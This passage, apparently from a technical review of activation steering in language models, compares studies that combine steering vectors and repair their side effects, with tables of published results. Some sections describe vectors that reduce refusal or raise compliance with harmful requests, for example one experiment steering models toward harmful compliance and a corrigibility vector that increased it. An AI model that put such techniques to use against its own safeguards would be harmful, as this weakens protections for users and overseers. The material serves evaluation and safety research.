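The judge should also score coherence in every run, to distinguish pairs of vectors that produce fluent text without either trait from pairs that produce gibberish.

### Language, short answers and fewer refusals

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They combined vectors for output language, conciseness and reduced refusal in two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (14 and 32 billion). They first tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then combined the vectors using the best settings. Language steering worked best at an early layer (layer 6 in the smallest model), and the other two vectors nearer the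 middle (layer 14).

As in AxBench, each combination got a single score, the harmonic mean of its success on each aim and the relevance of the answers. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for example, give 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. Kang and colleagues published the combined scores as charts, with a prompt that asked for the same things as the comparison:

| Combination | Average result compared with the prompt |
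|---|---|
| Language and reduced refusal | Better in all four models |
| Language and conciseness | Generally worse, and more variable between languages |
| All three | Better in all four models, but more variable than either pair |

Prompting was a weak baseline whenever refusal was involved, because models often refuse even when a prompt tells them not to, but asking for a short answer in German usually works. The difference between the first two rows may therefore be due more to the prompts than to how well the vectors combine.

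The scoring also cannot show whether any single answer met every aim, because Kang and colleagues averaged each measure over all the answers before taking the harmonic mean. If half the answers were long and in German, and the other half were short and in English, the language score would be 0.5 and the conciseness score could be similar, although no answer was both short and in German. A tester should score each answer on all the aims and report how many answers met them all.

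The three vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, which Kang and colleagues suggest may be why they combined well. The less successful pair, language and conciseness, overlapped slightly in later layers. In the larger Qwen model, adding the refusal vector to language steering reduced success only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers. Kang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The cosine similarities were all close to zero, which leaves little variation to test the idea with, and the overlaps they point to are in later layers than the ones where they added the vectors.

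The 171 pairs in Qwen3-8B only partly support the idea. Destructive pairs did have the highest average cosine, but constructive pairs had a higher average than dominant pairs, in which one trait was lost. If right angles mattered most, the dominant pairs should have combined best.

### The same vectors at every layer

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports a much worse result with simple addition. The researchers paired nine languages with 14 behavioural directions in nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They added each vector at every layer, using the strength that had worked best for it alone. The pairs scored 49.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 72.4 for prompting. The average ranged from 26.5 with Arabic as the target language to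 70.6 with English.

Gurgurov and colleagues also measured general knowledge and reasoning in two Llama models, on four multiple-choice tests:

| Steering | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| One vector | 62.3% |
| Two vectors | 41.6% |
| Three vectors | 39.2% |

The first vector lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and the second by a further 20.7. If the losses simply added, accuracy with two vectors would have been about 54 per cent, roughly 12 points higher than it was. This is only a rough estimate of the interaction, because each figure averages over many vectors. The third vector probably reduced accuracy so little because it was already not far above the 31 per cent or so that guessing would score on these tests.

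Steering too strongly could also produce this result, since even adding a vector to itself appears to produce an interaction when its dose-response curve is steep. A random second vector would again be the control.

### Pairs of writing styles

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, worked with 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or the style of a screenplay. For each one, they looked for the layer and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then combined the vectors in pairs in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

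| Method | Qwen: loss of trait expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss of trait expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

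Subbiah and colleagues describe the loss as at least 15 per cent, but the figures are points on a 100-point scale. The losses were between 22 and 52 per cent of the score with a single vector.

The first three methods differed only for pairs of traits with the same best layer. When two traits had different best layers, all three methods added each vector at its own layer. The table therefore does not give a clean estimate of how much removing overlap or separating the layers helps.

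Too much combined steering strength probably explains much of the incoherence in the first two rows. Subbiah and colleagues had chosen each vector's strength to get as much of the trait as possible within the coherence limit, so many of the vectors would already have been near that limit. Adding a second vector at full strength then pushed the pair past it.

Averaging at equal length avoids this because the combined push is smaller. Subbiah and colleagues set the strength to twice the average vector length, so when they combined two vectors, each contributed about as much as a typical vector at a strength of 1. They had tried values up to about 5 when searching for the best strength for each vector alone. The text stayed coherent, but some of the loss in trait expression must have come from the lower strength.

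Qwen at layer 20 is the most informative case because coherence was 75.9, almost exactly the limit used for single vectors, yet the traits still lost 20 points. Steering too strongly is therefore a poor explanation for the loss. But Subbiah and colleagues used one shared strength without tuning it for each pair. The first trait scored 63 and the second scored 50, so a better balance might have recovered some of the loss.

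Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors on summaries and emails. By the fourth vector, most methods showed no sign of the traits. With equal-length averaging, each added vector dilutes the others, so each of four vectors gets half the weight that each of two would. If the vectors are at right angles, going from two to four also shrinks the total push by 29 per cent. This would explain why coherence rose as more traits were added. Some of the vectors, which were tuned on short questions, had also transferred poorly to these longer tasks even when used alone.

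### Three directions over twelve layers

*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports the most extreme breakdown. Deng built vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism and added all three at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.82 to 25,173. In the instruction-tuned version, the same kind of steering cut correct answers on 50 school mathematics problems from 46 to 2.

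Deng attributes the collapse to the activations growing to as much as 3.4 times their normal length and to the vectors weakening each other. The cosine between the final activation and each vector's direction fell from 0.64–0.66 when that vector was used alone to 0.38–0.43 when all three were used together.

A version that held the length constant and removed the overlap between the vectors had a perplexity of 15.15. Without removing the overlap, perplexity was 15.49, so overlap had little to do with the collapse. But holding the length constant was not sufficient. When Deng applied both steps to the whole output of each layer, instead of only the part that comes from attention, the model again solved 2 of the 50 problems. The same settings now rotated the entire activation by up to about 9 degrees at each of the 12 layers, a far larger total change than rotating only the attention part.

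Deng attributes the weakening to the shared part of the vectors, which accumulates and crowds out what is distinctive about each. The vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, so they did share most of their direction. But the sum of three equally long vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them. Adding the vectors would therefore reduce the alignment only slightly, so most of the fall must come from how the model's layers respond to the sum.

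Adding three vectors this similar is closer to adding one vector three times than to adding three different vectors. If Deng added each at the same strength as when it was alone, the combined vector was about 2.8 times as long as a single one. The perplexity comparison has no result for a single vector added at all 12 layers, so it does not show whether combining the vectors caused the collapse or whether one would have been enough.

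### Right angles and personality traits

Several studies have tested whether vectors stop interfering once their overlap is removed. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this on the "Big Five" personality traits in two 8-billion-parameter models. They steered each trait up and then down, and a judge rated all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference between the two ratings in Llama, first with the original vectors and then with vectors adjusted to be exactly at right angles to each other.

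| Steered trait | Original: intended shift | Original: largest side effect | Right angles: intended shift | Right angles: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
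| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

The side effects were about as large as the intended effects, and removing the overlap hardly changed them. On average, the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the Mistral-family model. Fluency also fell, for example from 5.0 to about 4.4 when openness was steered up, although the 5.0 figure comes from a previous paper.

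One adjustment method removes overlaps one vector at a time. In Llama, the vectors it produced for conscientiousness and extraversion lowered those traits by about 3 points each instead of raising them. Vectors adjusted this way need to be validated again before they are combined with others.

These results don't contradict those of Kang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Bhandari and colleagues measured the side effects of steering one trait at a time. Kang and colleagues checked whether the intended effects survived when vectors were combined, and scored no other behaviours apart from relevance. Two vectors at right angles could keep their intended effects when combined and still have many side effects.

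The choice of behaviours also matters. The language of an answer has little to do with whether the model refuses, but an outgoing answer usually also sounds friendly and relaxed, so a judge will see several traits in it regardless of the vectors' geometry. The shifts of about 3 points are close to the maximum of 4, which suggests very strong steering. Weaker steering might have separated the traits better.

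Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined personality vectors in *PERSONA*, with more encouraging results. Adding the vectors for being outgoing and compassionate raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Adding the outgoing vector but subtracting the compassionate one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Their vectors were not all at right angles either, but they describe the secondary effects as predictable. They mainly checked whether scores moved in the expected direction, which is easier to achieve than keeping each effect at full size. Some of Zeng and colleagues' dominant pairs would also have passed that check.

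Other work also suggests that removing overlap between vectors does little for behaviour. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that the Big Five vectors were nearly at right angles to begin with, and that removing the remaining overlap had a negligible effect on what the models wrote. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends removing overlap but found that some interference remained. For instance, warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate because some training examples showed both traits. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing all the trait vectors to right angles made steering substantially weaker.

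### Why the results differ

| Study | Where the vectors went | How strong each one was | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | One layer, or five adjacent layers | Varied | Each vector alone | One of five behaviours worked at one layer, and two at separate layers |
| Zeng and colleagues | Both at layer 20 | The highest tested | Each vector's maximum alone | 64 of 171 pairs kept both traits |
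| Kang and colleagues | Language early, the others near the middle | Best alone, counting relevance | A prompt | Better in two of three combinations |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Every layer | Best alone | A prompt | Much worse |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Layer 16, layer 20 or both | Near the coherence limit, or diluted | Each vector alone | Both traits weakened |
| Deng | 12 layers in a row | Equal or fixed | No steering | Text collapsed |

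According to all the studies, a strength chosen for one vector is not a safe setting for a combination. The angle between two vectors is also a poor guide to their combined effect, though Kang and colleagues are a partial exception on this point.

Using separate layers does not seem to determine whether vectors combine well. Subbiah and colleagues used separate layers, and the text still became incoherent. In every model, Kang and colleagues added the refusal and conciseness vectors at the same layer, and the three-way combination still beat the prompt. Distance between layers might matter more, since Kang and colleagues added their language vector at a much earlier layer than the other two, while Subbiah and colleagues used layers that were at most a few apart.

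Strength explains more of the pattern. The worst failures occurred when researchers added vectors at many layers or at strengths close to the limit for a single vector. Kang and colleagues also used some of the highest strengths they tested, but they chose those strengths using a score that included relevance, so their vectors were less likely to be close to the point where the text breaks down.

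Some of the remaining disagreement arises because studies make different comparisons. A pair of vectors can outperform a prompt and still score 20 points lower than each vector alone. Developers can use the first comparison to decide whether steering is worth using, but only the second shows whether the vectors weaken each other. A study that reported both, along with results for a random second vector, could settle most of the conflict between these results.

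The company with the conciseness and warmth vectors has to tune their strengths again when it uses them together. It could run each vector at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its usual strength, which makes 16 combinations, and discard any that damage coherence. It should then check the rest for warnings and flattery as well as for length and warmth, because most studies of combinations scored only the intended traits, the quality of the text and general ability.

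## Reducing side effects and interference

When a drug candidate hits the wrong protein, chemists change the molecule and have to rerun the whole panel of tests, because small changes can have large effects. For example, two small changes turned the CAMKK2 inhibitor into its nearly inactive control. Similarly, a developer whose steering vector fails the panel can change the vector, or how it acts on the activations, and test it again.

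### The least disturbance for a given effect

Many shifts of the activation raise a behaviour by the same amount, but some disturb other features less. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the shift that disturbs other features least.

Let Δ be the shift. A feature with direction f changes by f · Δ. The average squared change over all features other than the steered one is

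D = ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average of ffᵀ

The matrix Σ records how the features cluster. Now fix the intended change at d · Δ = c, where d is the direction of the steered behaviour. At the minimum of D, the gradient 2ΣΔ has to be proportional to d, which gives

Δ = c Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

If features pointed equally in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the best shift would be along d.

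Suppose activations have two dimensions, d = (1, 0), and Σ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it, so the other features tend to lie along both axes at once. The plain shift (1, 0) causes a disturbance of 1. Σ⁻¹d is (1.33, −0.67), which becomes (1, −0.5) when scaled so that its first number is 1. This shift makes the same intended change with a disturbance of 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, a quarter less than the plain shift.

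The new shift disturbs features less on average, but it can disturb individual features more. A feature along the diagonal (1, −1), for example, changes by 0.71 under the plain shift and by 1.06 under the new one. If that feature were refusal, the new shift would damage refusal more than the plain shift does.

A developer can protect important features by giving them more weight in Σ. Because nobody can list all of a model's features, Nguyen and colleagues instead estimated Σ in their experiments from 100,000 activations recorded on web text. This protects the directions that are most active on everyday text. Behaviours that are rare on the web may get little protection unless the developer estimates Σ from text that contains them.

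The full method also keeps the activation's length constant and fixes its final cosine similarity with d. The simple formula does not work under these constraints, so the method starts with a plain rotation towards d and then takes steps that reduce D. Nguyen and colleagues took only one such step, which slowed text generation by 1 to 4 per cent compared with no steering.

They steered four models to comply with harmful requests and checked perplexity and six short ability tests. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher than with simple addition. The plain rotation, which ignores Σ, did almost as well:

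| Model | Success with plain rotation | Success with correction | Accuracy with plain rotation | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of the advantage over addition must therefore come from something the two rotations share, such as keeping the activation's length constant. The correction might help more with further steps. It helped most consistently on school mathematics, where it raised scores in all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but that test had only 100 questions.

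In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as the calculated disturbance rose on all six tests, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Some correlation is inevitable because the disturbance and the loss of accuracy both grow with steering strength. The length of the shift alone might have predicted the loss nearly as well.

### Measuring disturbance in the output

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure the disturbance by how much a shift changes the model's next-token probabilities. For small shifts, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about

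½ ΔᵀGΔ, where G = JᵀHJ

J describes how the later layers transform a small shift, and H describes how the transformed shift changes the probabilities. The best shift is proportional to G⁻¹q, where q is the direction in which the steered concept rises fastest. This is the earlier formula with G in place of Σ. Unlike Σ, G accounts for the later layers and depends on the text the model is processing.

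Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They steered with each method until the new form reached the same probability, then measured how much the probabilities of all unrelated tokens changed. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's change to FishBack's. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
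|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Vector from a single pair of prompts | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| FishBack without G | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Across all five methods, the ratios ran from 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.8 to 3.6 on the larger models. The third row isolates the contribution of G, which helps, but less than one would expect from the headline figures. FishBack did worse than the mean difference in about three cases out of ten, and G made no significant difference in the deepest layers tested in the larger models.

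Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough, because they prove that ignoring G can never give smaller side effects for small shifts. But the proof concerns next-token probabilities, and even a small change in these can matter a great deal at the first word of a refusal. Siu and colleagues found that vectors kept within a limit on this kind of divergence still did considerable damage. Verb forms also come with a list of target tokens, which makes it easy to say what should stay the same, while warmth has no such list. The calculation also takes a few hundred partial runs of the model per case on the larger models.

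### Rebuilding a vector from examples

If the tester knows which behaviour the vector damages, example prompts can guide the repair. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start from the faulty vector v₀ and adjust it to minimise

L(v) = ‖z(v) − z(v₀)‖² on harmless prompts + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on harmful prompts

Here z is the activation a few layers after the injection point. The first term keeps the original vector's effect where the developer wants it, and the second pulls the model back to its unsteered state on harmful requests. λ sets the balance between them. After each adjustment, the method restores the vector's original length, so it cannot succeed just by making the vector weaker.

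The method applies the same vector to both kinds of prompt, so it needs a direction that keeps the wanted effect but barely changes responses to harmful requests. Such directions may well exist, since earlier work found hundreds of distinct directions that produce the same behaviour.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 per cent. Subtracting the refusal direction did not fully undo this, and in Llama-3.1-8B it also weakened the intended effect. The rebuilt vector lowered Qwen's rate to between 26.6 and 34.7 per cent, depending on λ and the layer used for comparison. The rate was still above the unsteered level in five of the seven published settings. In Llama, it was below the unsteered level in every published setting.

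Aravindan and colleagues also repaired a refusal vector that made the models refuse harmless requests:

| Model and vector | Full answers to harmless requests | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, original | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen, rebuilt | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama, none | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama, original | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama, rebuilt | 41.0% | 20.3% |

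The Llama result is almost exactly halfway between no steering and the original vector, so using the original at a lower strength might have worked just as well. In Qwen, the rebuilt vector clearly did better than such a compromise. A straight line between the first two rows would give only about 51 per cent full answers at 27.5 per cent harmful compliance. Dose-response curves are not straight lines, though, so the fair control is to run the original vector at several lower strengths, a comparison Aravindan and colleagues did not report.

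They also warn that the method can fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are hard to separate. For example, if a vector makes the model answer in German, returning the model to its unsteered state on harmful prompts may make it answer in English again.

### Repairs for combinations

The simplest way to reduce interference between two steering vectors is to remove their overlap, although steering with one of two orthogonal vectors can still affect the behaviour the other targets. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* removes the overlap and also moves the activation to a chosen position along each vector, instead of shifting it by a fixed amount.

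The order of these moves matters unless the overlap is removed. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation starts at zero, and the target is a position of 1 along both. Setting the first direction and then the second leaves the activation at 1.24 along the first and 1 along the second. The reverse order swaps these values, so the trait set last is exact and the other overshoots. The paper's remedy is to write the activation as a multiple of one vector plus a multiple of the other. Changing one multiple then leaves the other unchanged, so the order no longer matters.

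The main tests used multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured how much one trait's score varied as the strength of the second vector changed, for vectors with an average cosine of 0.76:

| Method | Variation in the trait's score |
|---|---|
| Adding the vectors | 1.51 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting positions, measured trait last | 0.36 |
| Setting positions without overlap, either order | 0.83 |

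Removing the overlap made the interference the same in both orders but did not reduce it overall, since the 0.83 is higher than the average of the two rows above it, 0.67. Most of the improvement over addition came from setting positions. The range over which a trait could be steered also roughly doubled compared with addition, so weaker steering alone does not explain the lower variation.

One of the paper's examples aimed for less sycophancy and more warmth, which is close to what the company with the customer assistant wants. Unsteered, the model chose the sycophantic answer 85 per cent of the time and the warm one 61.5 per cent. Adding the two vectors lowered these rates to 51.5 and 30 per cent. The repaired version kept the sycophantic rate at 51.5 per cent and brought the warm rate back up to 43 per cent, still well below that of the unsteered model.

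Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, replace separate steps with one joint rotation. Their method works in four steps:

1. **Build a shared space.** It contains two directions for each trait.
2. **Check each token.** If the activation already points towards every wanted trait, the method leaves it alone.
3. **Choose a target.** Traits that the activation opposes most get the most weight.
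4. **Rotate.** The part of the activation inside the shared space turns to the target and keeps its length. The rest stays the same.

This can still weaken one trait while correcting another. Suppose the directions for two traits are at right angles, and the activation has components of −3 along the first and +1 along the second. Only the first trait needs correcting, so the target points entirely along its direction. The rotation changes the first component to 3.16 but also reduces the second from +1 to 0.

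Steering Llama-3.2-3B toward three traits at once, chosen from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, raised the average trait score from 1.9 out of 10 to 2.3 with addition and 3.8 with joint rotation. Coherence fell from 93 out of 100 to 86 with addition and 90 with joint rotation. But with three conversational tones, the score for the weakest tone fell by about one point under both methods.

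Much of the gain comes from an optional extra push after the rotation, and this push is a form of addition. For pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was about 1.7 without steering, 2.4 with rotation alone and 3.5 with both rotation and the push. Doubling the push cut coherence from 82 to 57, so this method also needs a dose-response curve.

Applying a separate rotation for each trait worked poorly. Rotating for empathy and sycophancy one after the other left sycophancy at its unsteered level in both orders. Empathy stayed at its unsteered level of 6.8 when its rotation came first and reached 7.3 when it came last. Joint rotation raised empathy to 8.8 and sycophancy to 3.4. All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 answers, so the difference between the two orders could easily be chance.

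*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) changes how the vectors are made. Each vector is the direction of a linear classifier trained to separate high from low examples of a trait. For the second trait, the training data include activations that the first vector has already shifted by random amounts, so the new direction must still separate high from low examples after the shift. The third trait's classifier trains on activations shifted by both earlier vectors, and so on.

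The training order matters because each vector adapts only to those trained before it. A developer who changes an early vector would therefore have to retrain the later ones.

In Llama-3-8B, the aim was high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
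| Vectors from separate training | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors from sequential training | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential training, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training achieved much more of the intended change with much less damage. Its success also depends on choosing suitable layers, as the last row shows. For a single vector, Hoppe and colleagues had allowed perplexity to rise by at most 50 per cent and a text-quality score to fall by at most 25 per cent. The combination raised perplexity by 46 per cent and lowered the score by 23 per cent, which leaves little room for a fourth trait. The trait scores come from the model's descriptions of itself in a personality questionnaire, so they don't measure how it would treat a customer.

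### What each repair was tested on

| Repair | Behaviours steered | Other scores checked | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least disturbance (Nguyen and colleagues) | Refusal | Perplexity and six ability tests | Everyday behaviour |
| Output-based measure (Wang and colleagues) | Three verb forms | Next-token probabilities | Any written answer |
| Rebuilding (Aravindan and colleagues) | Corrigibility, survival instinct, refusal | Harmful requests, or harmless ones for the refusal vector | Abilities and jailbreaks |
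| Removing overlap (*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*) | Pairs of traits | The other trait in the pair | Abilities and refusal |
| Joint rotation (Ghasemi and colleagues) | Tones and personality traits | Coherence and six ability tests | Refusal |
| Sequential training (Hoppe and colleagues) | One personality profile | Perplexity, text quality and two multiple-choice tests | Refusal and everyday behaviour |

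None of the six studies reran anything like a full panel. Each looked for specific damage and showed that a repair reduced it, but the example with Σ shows how another behaviour can get worse at the same time.

### When the panel becomes the target

Repeatedly repairing a vector against the same panel makes the panel a less reliable test. Suppose a company makes 20 repaired versions of its conciseness vector, all of which omit a needed warning in 10 per cent of answers. With 300 prompts, chance typically shifts each measured rate by about 1.7 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to omit warnings in about 6.8 per cent of answers. Testing that version on new prompts for the same behaviour would probably give a rate closer to 10 per cent.

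A repair that works on new prompts may still fail on other kinds of prompts. Aravindan and colleagues used 32 harmful prompts to shape their corrigibility vector and a separate 320 to test it, which shows that the repair did not depend on the original 32. But both sets contain direct harmful requests from the same benchmark, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks.

A withheld panel, which someone outside the team runs on the finished vector, should also include new prompts for the behaviours already on the main panel, some in another form or language. If that person reports only whether the vector passed, the team has less to tune towards.

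Replacing the withheld panel after each failure only partly solves the problem. If a harmful vector has a 10 per cent chance of passing a fresh panel by luck, five attempts give it a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once. The company should decide in advance how many repairs it will allow and prepare that many withheld panels.

### What to do after a failed test

The cheapest remedies come first:

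1. **Lower the strength.** The dose-response curves already show whether a weaker vector would shorten answers enough and stay within every loss limit. For a pair of vectors, the grid of tested strengths does the same.
2. **Repair the vector.** This is most promising when the vector does much more damage than its matched controls, since another direction may then do less. Rebuilding from examples suits a single known harm, while keeping the activation's length constant is a reasonable first attempt against a broad loss of ability. For a pair, sequential training has the most encouraging results, though from only one profile. The repaired vector has to beat the original at a strength with the same intended effect, then pass the whole panel and a withheld one.
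3. **Restrict it to certain prompts.** If the damage is confined to requests with a medical or financial risk, a classifier can switch the vector off for them. Suppose steering removes 12 warnings per 100 such requests and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of them. The loss falls to about 1.2 warnings per 100, or more if the requests it misses are also the ones where the model most easily forgets the warning. The panel has to test the classifier and the vector together.
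4. **Use a prompt instead.** The company already has panel results for its best prompt and can switch to it if they are within the limits.
5. **Abandon the vector.** The company should do this when the allowed repairs run out and no restriction or prompt meets the limits. For a serious failure, such as compliance with harmful requests, it should not relax the limit to let the vector through.

The measurements from an abandoned vector are still worth keeping, because they can help to predict the side effects of similar vectors.
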